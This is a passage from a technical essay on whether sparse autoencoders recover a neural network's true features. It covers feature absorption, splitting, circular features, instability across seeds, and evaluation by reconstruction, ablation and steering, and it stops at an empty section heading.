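That worry is justified for features that form a hierarchy. Let $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where the child feature $\mathbf c$ fires only when the parent feature $\mathbf p$ does. Half of the activations are $\mathbf p$ and half are $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$. The true dictionary uses one latent for $\mathbf p$ and two for $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$. A false dictionary replaces $\mathbf c$ with $(\mathbf p + \mathbf c)/\sqrt 2$ and represents $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$ with that latent alone, at strength $\sqrt 2$.

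| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average number of active latents (L0) | Average sum of strengths (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ (true) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $\mathbf p$ and $(\mathbf p + \mathbf c)/\sqrt 2$ (false) | 0 | 1 | 1.21 |

The false dictionary is better on both measures of sparsity and no worse at reconstruction. (Because $\mathbf p$ is always present here, an SAE could also put it in the constant offset. Adding enough activations with neither feature rules this out and leaves the comparison as it is.)

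Training wouldn't stay at the true dictionary even if it started there. Tilt the second latent from $\mathbf c$ towards $\mathbf p$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between it and $\mathbf p$. For angles between 90 and 45 degrees, the sum of strengths needed to represent $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$ is

$$1 + \tan(\theta/2).$$

The penalty is 2 at 90 degrees, 1.67 at 67.5 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees, so every small tilt from 90 towards 45 degrees lowers it. More data of the same kind would not change this, and a better optimiser would reach the false dictionary sooner.

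Using a TopK SAE, which has no penalty term, doesn't solve the problem. If the SAE can use only one latent per activation, it needs the false dictionary to reconstruct the data. Both dictionaries have zero loss if it can use two, so the objective doesn't favor either. The post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* argues that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features into its latents, and that the only valid setting is the true L0, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

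Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't apply to this example because the data contain only two lines, one along $\mathbf p$ and one along $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$. Someone who saw only the data would have no reason to think of $\mathbf c$. An engineer may face the same situation when two instruction bits always change together in compiled programs. The engineer can flip one of them and see what happens, but an SAE learns only from the activations the text produces.

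### Absorption in language models

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports finding this pattern in real SAEs and names it feature absorption. A latent for a specific feature takes over part of a general feature, and the general feature's latent stops firing on inputs where the specific feature is present.

They first produced it with four planted features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned each of them perfectly. They then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct direction but switched off whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still learned the other two features perfectly.

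Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy or fixed strengths. In one variant, feature 1 fired without feature 0 in 5 per cent of cases, and a weaker form of absorption remained. In another, the strength of feature 0 varied slightly. The latent for feature 0 fired at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the strength of feature 0 fell to 0.75.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They describe its degree by a number $\delta$, from 0 for none to 1 for complete absorption. The reconstruction is perfect throughout, and the average penalty is

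$$q_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + q_{\text{parent}},$$

where $q_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both features are active and $q_{\text{parent}}$ the probability that only the parent is. With equal shares, the penalty falls from 1.5 to 1. The saving is larger than in the table above because the proof does not hold the length of the decoder directions at 1.

"A is for Absorption" tested language models on a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent usually fires, so it adds about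 as much of the "starts with S" direction.

The researchers checked this by switching off latents one at a time. Switching off latent 1085 lowered the score of the correct letter far more than switching off any other. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model uses the probe's direction in latent 1085 to spell the word, and someone who relied on latent 6510 to find words beginning with S would miss this one.

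They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly dominates. However, all of this evidence comes from spelling, where the hierarchy between a word and its first letter is unusually strict, so SAEs may absorb less when the features are more loosely related.

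### Merging and splitting

Absorption is one of several errors that can result from the objective alone. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, analyses the loss an SAE would have with unlimited data. This separates faults of the objective from those of the encoder, the training procedure or a small sample. In the paper's model, merging and splitting are fixed properties of the objective. Absorption develops sequentially, because each latent the SAE has already learned changes what remains for the others to reconstruct. The paper explains in the same way why runs with different random starts reach different solutions.

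An SAE can merge two features that always fire together because one latent along their sum incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents. Splitting can happen even when the features are independent. Suppose that $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ fire independently, so that some activations are $\mathbf p$, some $\mathbf c$ and some $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$, and that the SAE has a third latent. If that latent points along $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$, it cuts the penalty on the joint activations from 2 to 1.41. The dictionary then contains both true directions and a third that corresponds to no planted feature. Conjecture's test could not have exposed such extra latents, because its score compared each true feature only with the nearest latent.

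*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that as the dictionary widens, its categories become finer until every ray in the data (all positive multiples of one activation) has its own concept. The dictionary is then a list of the data. The proof assumes $n(n+1)/2$ latents for $n$ activations, which is far more than anyone would train (500,500 for a thousand activations). But it means that widening an SAE will not make it converge on a final list of features just because the network has one.

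Dorrell also derives conditions that the features in any optimal dictionary must satisfy. One is that no feature is active only when another is. This rules out the true dictionary in the example above, because $\mathbf c$ fires only when $\mathbf p$ does. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" can satisfy the conditions, but "animal" and "mammal" together cannot. In an often-cited case of splitting, a small SAE had one latent for text in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits, while a larger one had separate latents for digits, for letters and for encoded ASCII text. Dorrell thinks it is probably a mistake to conclude from this that the language model has no general concept of base64, since dictionary learning would split the hierarchy whether or not the model represents it.

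The analysis concerns ideal solutions, which a trained SAE may not reach. Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions on their training dataset but increasingly failed them on less similar datasets. This supports the theory as a description of real SAEs and suggests that their latents are optimal for a particular body of text.

The workshop paper also explains that researchers have to score a latent's direction and its firing separately, because an SAE can get either one right without the other. In the false dictionary above, the first latent points exactly along $\mathbf p$ but fires on only half of the inputs that contain $\mathbf p$. The second fires on exactly the inputs that contain $\mathbf c$, but its cosine similarity with $\mathbf c$ is only 0.71. According to the paper, the two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, such as when single features dominate the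 inputs.

None of these results shows that a network lacks a finite set of features, because the objective gives the wrong answer even in the toy examples, which have exactly two.

### Features that are not single directions

The examples so far assume that every feature is a direction, but some features may not be. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models represent days, years and colours in circles. A circle suits the days of the week because Monday follows Sunday. But a circle takes up two dimensions, and no single direction represents "day of the week".

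This matters for SAEs because every design assumes something about the shape of concepts and may miss those that do not fit. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), a ReLU SAE assumes that a flat boundary can separate a concept from the others, while a TopK SAE assumes that concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions.

A finite dictionary can still approximate a circle. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, reproduce the days of the week exactly. For a quantity that varies continuously, the number of latents needed depends on the accuracy required. If one latent is active at a time and $M$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the largest error is $\sin(\pi/M)$. It takes 32 latents to keep the error below 10 per cent and 315 to keep it below 1 per cent.

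The cost rises steeply with dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature with $d$ dimensions and strength $t$, and allow at most $k$ latents to represent it at once, where $k$ is less than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on the error. With one latent at a time, the exponent is $d-1$. For an error of 10 per cent, $t/\varepsilon$ is 10, and raising it to that exponent gives 10 for two dimensions, 100 for three and 100,000 for six. If the SAE may use $d$ latents at once, just $d$ of them represent the feature exactly.

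An SAE could therefore represent a circle with two latents at right angles, if strengths may be negative. But the L1 penalty discourages this, much as in the hierarchical example. With two latents, the penalty is 1.41 for a point halfway between them and averages 1.27 over the circle. With a latent pointing straight at the point, it is only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the loss falls if an inactive latent rotates to a position between the existing two, and that further latents keep lowering it until they are about $\lambda/t$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The number of latents then grows like $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$. For a three-dimensional feature, halving $\lambda$ should therefore produce about four times as many latents, although the network is the same.

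The proof assumes that the feature takes every direction in its subspace equally often, so it does not apply to seven isolated points. How much splitting it explains therefore depends on how many features vary continuously. In a test with a planted circle, sphere and helix, five standard SAE designs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of nearly parallel latents. These latents approximated the shapes well enough for reconstruction, but someone counting them would have mistaken one feature for dozens.

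Dalili and Mahdavi instead learn groups of directions and count a whole group as one active unit. They prove that, for one such feature on its own, a single group that spans the right subspace gives the lowest loss, provided the group is large enough and its own penalty is not weighted too heavily. With subspaces as the units, the list of features can be finite even if each feature varies continuously.

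They compared six designs on the same activations from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. On the first-letter task, the absorption score was 0.046 for the grouped version and 0.114 for the best of the standard designs, a TopK SAE. Explained variance was almost the same, at 98.9 and 99.3 per cent. The lower absorption is a clear improvement, but it doesn't establish that the features of GPT-2 are multi-dimensional. Even if $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ are each a single direction, a group of two directions could hold both, and absorption would then have no advantage. The method determines the plane containing them but not their directions within it, so a researcher would still have to separate the two features.

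## Whether a network has units comparable to those an engineer designs

Most engineers who recovered instruction sets had no help from the chips' designers, but the designers' choices still made the recovery easier. Designers usually give each bit a single function to keep the wiring simple, which is why bit flipping works so well. They also have to keep the encoding consistent, because different people write the compiler, assembler and disassembler, and these tools must all use the same encoding as the chip. If the designers moved a register field without telling anyone, existing programs would stop working.

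Real instruction sets are less tidy than this suggests. x86 has grown by additions since 1978, and each new processor had to keep running old programs. Craaijo and colleagues mention several leftovers. Segment registers once helped programs reach more memory, but the processor now treats four of the six as zero. The prefixes that repeat an instruction work with only a handful of instructions, and the processor ignores them before the rest. The prefix that selects 16-bit arithmetic is also part of the encoding of some SSE instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. Hayes and colleagues also found few rules that hold across instructions in NVIDIA's newer encodings.

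Some of the units libLISA recovered, such as the undocumented VPERMQ encodings on AMD's chips, are probably accidental. A designer's intent therefore seems to help recovery indirectly, by making the code regular. A network could in principle have similar regularity without a designer.

### The basis that an activation function favours

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, whether or not the resulting network has cleanly separated parts. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A unit that combines fish and fingers works well for such a model, but an engineer designing a fish detector would not choose it.

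Activations also lack anything like the compiler and assembler that hold an encoding in place. Only the later layers use them, and training adjusts those layers at the same time. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $\mathbf a$ by a matrix $W$. If a matrix $R$ rotates every activation, a matching change to $W$ cancels the rotation exactly:

$$(W R^{-1})(R\,\mathbf a) = W\mathbf a.$$

Changing the axes used to describe an activation can change every number in it without changing what the network computes, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

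An activation function such as ReLU removes most of this freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes matter. Olah calls such axes a privileged basis. This basis is a small piece of design, since a person chose the activation function.

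The privileged basis is of limited help. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The residual stream has no obvious privileged basis, because no function like ReLU acts on its entries one by one. Even in parts of a network that have one, many neurons mix unrelated features. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

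Agreement between researchers also isn't enough to show that they have found good units for understanding a network. Everyone who opens a network's files finds the same neurons, and would do so even if neurons were poor units for understanding it.

### SAEs that differ only in their starting weights

If the features belong to the network and not to the SAE, two SAEs with different random starting weights should find the same ones. A number called the seed determines those weights. In an early check, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two seeds.

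*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a more thorough test, with a worse result. Two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, were trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model built for research, using the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The researchers paired the latents one to one, as in the MCC formula, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

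Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet the latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima of the SAE's loss function, and conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

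In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in other runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if any latent in the other run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The share of these rarely reappearing latents fell with more training, but levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

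The latents that rarely reappeared also mattered less. They fired less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable latent removed in a separate test. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions. Many unstable latents responded to surface details. "Substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

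Together, the unstable latents from one run spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that each SAE finds the same region but divides it up differently. They tested this by planting 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that dividing up a region differently can make latents unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

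### The case for demanding consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have given up on consistency too early. They compute the MCC between two learned dictionaries, instead of between a learned and a planted one, and report a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. They want researchers to publish this score routinely and aim for higher consistency.

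The score of 0.80 and the overlap of 42 per cent conflict less than they appear to, because the first is an average similarity and the second is the share of latents that pass a threshold in two separate matchings. Song and colleagues also used SAEs with half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs overlap more. Similarity varied considerably across the 16,383 pairs, with 13,640 above 0.58 but 1,320 below 0.34. When a language model compared the explanations of paired latents on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

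Latents that fire more often were more consistent, with averages ranging from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues see improving the consistency of rare latents as an open problem, since rare features can be critical.

Their theoretical argument relies on a uniqueness theorem similar to Hillar and Sommer's. TopK SAEs enforce exact sparsity, and training reduces reconstruction error, so they should come close to satisfying the theorem's conditions. In a small test with 16 planted features, three active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the planted features. The theorem would require 940,800 suitable activations for this case, but 50,000 were enough. However, every set of three features could occur in that test, which is unlikely in real text.

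It also remains unclear which design is the most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK did better than the standard ReLU design, which scored only 0.63 in the small test. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on language models, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose results for GPT-2 include these:

| SAE design | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents in nearly every run | Latents in almost no other run |
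|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Song and colleagues chose the most consistent settings they could find for each design, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. But they note that many of the standard SAE's latents rarely fired, which lowered its average.

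In the table, the ReLU SAE is the most stable but explains the least variance. This trade-off is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE initialized with them. Its latents were more reproducible than those of an ordinary TopK SAE, and it explained nearly as much variance.

### What a larger dictionary adds

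The researcher must also choose the number of latents, which changes what the latents represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. The paper compares eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, by moving latents from one SAE into another.

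Larger SAEs did capture information that smaller ones missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent.

Other latents only re-encoded information the smaller SAE already contained. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination and use only one for a blue square, which is sparser. The sparsity objective therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

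To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with E, among others. This is good evidence that many latents are combinations of simpler parts. But the parts explained only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so it is not good evidence that anyone has found the basic units.

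An instruction set has no single correct level of detail either, since where the opcode ends is partly a convention. But its designer chooses one level and fixes it in a list, which an SAE lacks. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of SAE and choosing the one that suits the task. They also found that 94 per cent of latents matched between SAEs of the same size. That is far above Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because Leask and colleagues used smaller SAEs of the more stable ReLU type and compared only decoder directions.

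### Similar features in different networks

If separately trained networks develop the same features, those features are less likely to be an accident of one training run. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that found corresponding SAE latents in language models with different architectures. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites an older comparison of two networks in which some neurons matched a single neuron in the other network, while others matched only as groups.

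The method of comparison can make networks look more alike than they are. Some researchers train one SAE on several networks at once, so its latents match across networks by design. Another study matched latents between layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the collection it used were initialized with the same random seed. The shared seed probably accounts for some of the similarity.

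Similar features could also reflect the text the networks process rather than how the networks work. Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which processed text but had learned nothing from it, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic explanations of the remaining latents still scored well, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence than reproducibility that a latent reflects how the network works.

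### Whether rival dictionaries can both be right

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that if interpretability aims to uncover a network's true mechanism, and two SAEs from different runs propose different mechanisms, they "surely cannot both be correct". This is true of rival answers to one question, but two lists of units can differ without contradicting each other. For example, libLISA's encodings do not match the manual's categories, yet both predict what the processor does. Similarly, an activation described as containing "blue" and "square" can also be described as containing "blue square".

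Experiments with planted features show that training runs can disagree even when the features are real. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data that had 80 planted features. The SAEs scored 0.95 against the planted features but only 0.77 against each other. The first score counts only the best 80 latents, while the second also includes the 80 spare ones, which differed from run to run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that an SAE doesn't reveal a unique set of features, using the case of two true features that always occur together. That argument assumes the two features exist, so it shows a limit on recovery and leaves open whether features exist.

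A more useful test is whether rival dictionaries predict the network equally well. SAEs that differ only in their seed reconstruct almost equally well overall. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image-processing networks. Within each setting, the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained differed by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes. They replaced GPT-2's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive ability was preserved, relative to setting the activations to zero. The SAE with 768 latents preserved 91.5 per cent, and the one with 98,304 preserved 98.0 per cent.

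Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations exactly but do so with different latents. Suppose the activations lie in a plane, and one dictionary has latents along the horizontal and vertical axes while another has them along the two diagonals. Both reconstruct the point (1, 0) exactly. Removing the horizontal latent leaves (0, 0), but removing a diagonal latent leaves (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5). A researcher who edits the network one latent at a time will therefore get different results with each dictionary.

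Li measured how often this matters. He removed a latent from a network's activations, separately removed its partner (a latent in another seed's SAE), and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Network and layer | Latents in the SAE | Average number active | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
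|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41.3% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 69.9% | 57.5% |

None of the pairs passed when Li used SAEs with random directions or shuffled the partners, so even 12 per cent is far above chance. But similar directions weren't enough for a pair to pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs with clearly similar encoder and decoder directions failed in the first setting. The results may understate what is possible, because each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, and 552 active latents for a vector of 768 numbers is not very sparse.

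Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. This barely raised the number of passes, for example from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560 pairs in the last setting. Most failures therefore probably don't come from one latent splitting into several. They could still come from different axes in the same plane, because no fixed weighting of the two diagonals reproduces the removal of the horizontal axis at every point.

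Even two SAEs with similar dictionaries can encode the same input differently. If a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", one encoder may represent a blue square with two latents and another with one. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between the dictionaries of different runs, but only about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input were the same in both runs.

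Their attempts to improve this show that stability and accuracy are separate goals. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to about 31 of 40 latents. But when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction, the model's prediction loss was 4.00, slightly worse than the 3.97 with the ordinary TopK SAE. A version with a more elaborate encoder had the lowest loss, 3.91, and the least overlap, about 22 of 40. The same version was almost perfectly stable on planted features, which suggests that training is part of the difficulty on real activations.

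Non-uniqueness alone therefore doesn't rule out feature recovery, but it limits what one SAE can establish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, report how stable they are across seeds, and test them by intervening on the network. Features handled this way are enough to predict or adjust a particular behaviour. Paulo and Belrose describe a more ambitious hope, which is to list every feature of a model and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie. A single run can't supply that list because each run misses interpretable latents that other runs find.

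## What running a network can and cannot confirm

Researchers can experiment on a neural network more freely than engineers can on a processor. Even libLISA can observe only part of a processor's state. Someone with a network's files can read every activation, change any of them partway through a computation, and run the later layers on the altered value.

Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust a network's weights, can also calculate how much an output would change if an activation rose slightly. One backward pass gives this slope for every activation. Bits have no equivalent measurement, so an engineer who wants to know which of an instruction's 128 bits matter has to flip them one at a time.

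Running a network is therefore an excellent way to test its behaviour, but the results are only numbers. Suppose a researcher pushes an activation along some direction, and the probability that the next word is "Paris" rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The direction might stand for Paris, France, capital cities, or a mixture that happens to favour the word. Running the network doesn't reveal what the direction stands for, or provide a list of the network's true features to check a guess against.

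### Why a mismatch settles less

If an instruction adds two numbers, it must return 8 when given 3 and 5. Any other result refutes the guess that it adds, which is why libLISA's search for counterexamples works. A guess about a neural feature, however, is usually a phrase, such as "mentions of living rooms".

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested a latent with that description in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The latent's AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all.

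This result does not clearly refute the description. The latent may detect the English words rather than the concept, in which case the description needs only a small correction. Or the model may have a general concept of living rooms that the SAE has split across several latents. The English score was also a hundredth short of perfect, but nobody would reject the description over so small a gap.

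SAE reconstructions leave out part of the activation, so an experiment that uses them contains some error even if the guess is right. Researchers therefore score features by degree, using several methods.

### Reconstruction and replacement loss

Reconstruction error is the easiest measure to compute. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), SAEs with 32 active latents explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested how well various scores distinguish one SAE from another, and none was as clear and stable as reconstruction error. But the experiments with planted features showed that even a precise measure of reconstruction can provide very little evidence about whether an SAE has recovered the features.

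The small part that an SAE misses may also matter a great deal to the network. Researchers therefore replace the activations with their reconstructions, let the later layers continue, and measure the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next word. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

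Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace them. Leask and colleagues used the same measure to compare SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2.

The formula can make the damage look small. If the three losses are 3, 3.35 and 10, the score is $6.65/7$, or 95 per cent. But the increase from 3 to 3.35 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word has fallen by about 30 per cent. The score is still high because replacing the whole layer with zeros increases the loss by much more, from 3 to 10.

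A high score shows that the reconstruction preserves most of what the later layers use, but not that the latents are the right units, because the later layers receive only the sum of the latents' contributions. The two dictionaries in the previous section that divided one plane along different axes would have the same loss.

Training an SAE to do better on this test does not reliably improve it on other measures. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned SAEs for Gemma 2 2B so that the model's predictions changed less when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. The ReLU SAEs improved on some measures, including how well a few latents could predict labelled properties of text, but did notably worse on others.

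### What only an edit can reveal

Replacement tests all the latents together. To test a single latent, a researcher can set its strength to zero, which is called ablation, or raise its strength, which is called steering. Both can reveal things that aren't in any record of the network's normal activity.

Suppose every text produces an activation $(a_1, a_2)$ of the form $(t, t)$. One network outputs $a_1 + a_2$ and another outputs $2a_1$. Both output $2t$ on every text, so the recorded activations and outputs can't be used to distinguish them. But lowering $a_2$ by 1 reduces the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

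Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. If the average edit moves activations in a direction in which the recorded activations never differ, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The importance of this result depends on how much the records cover. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which a group's activations differed. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, so larger groups would cover more.

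The slopes from backpropagation supply the missing information for small edits. If $\Delta(\mathbf a)$ is the change to the activation and $\nabla F(\mathbf a)$ contains the slopes of the output $F$, the predicted average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb E\big[\Delta(\mathbf a)^{\top}\,\nabla F(\mathbf a)\big].$$

In the example, the slopes are (1, 1) for the first network and (2, 0) for the second. The edit is (0, −1), so the formula correctly predicts changes of −1 and 0.

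Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks latents by how their activity varies with the answer put latent 102779 first and latent 99439 twenty-third. Ablating latent 102779 barely changed the probability, although it altered the activation four times as much as ablating latent 99439, which raised the probability to 0.403. The slopes had predicted both results closely. The researchers chose this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

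The results for four combinations of model and SAE are better evidence. When ablating a latent changed the output, the slopes correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Linear probes fitted to the recorded activations were right in only 17 to 35 per cent, whereas random guessing would be right in about half. Some of the probes' failures probably occur because they read only the last position in the text, so they predict no change when a latent fires only earlier.

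### How well latents steer

Steering is a practical tool as well as a test, since companies would like to control what a model writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. A language model then generated texts with and without each concept, so the researchers could test detection as well as steering.

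For steering, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that mentioned the concept in every sentence but ignored the instruction scored zero.

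| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
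| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not possible |

The SAE latents did poorly at detecting concepts that came from their own descriptions. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best fitted the labelled examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering got slightly worse. The improvement in detection suggests that many of the descriptions were probably wrong or too narrow. The gap between detection and steering is even clearer for the linear probes, which had nearly the best detection and the worst steering in the table. A direction can therefore be a good sign that a concept is present and still have little influence on what the model does with it.

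But better labels can make a large difference. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that Stack Exchange users put on their posts, then tested the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum in Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, these latents steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

The comparison with AxBench is imperfect because the tags were simpler concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them. The researchers selected the best matches, so the result doesn't describe a typical latent. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the difference between latents and prompting on the concept score almost disappeared. AxBench seems to have underestimated what well-labelled latents can do.

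Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering would confirm a latent's true label. For example, it confirms that pushing the model in a given direction makes it write about baseball. It is weaker evidence that the direction is one of the model's own units. If a latent combined a general feature with a specific one, as in absorption, steering with it would bring both into the text and could score well. The difference between two average activations can also steer a model, and nobody considers it a basic unit.

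### When the test itself may be wrong

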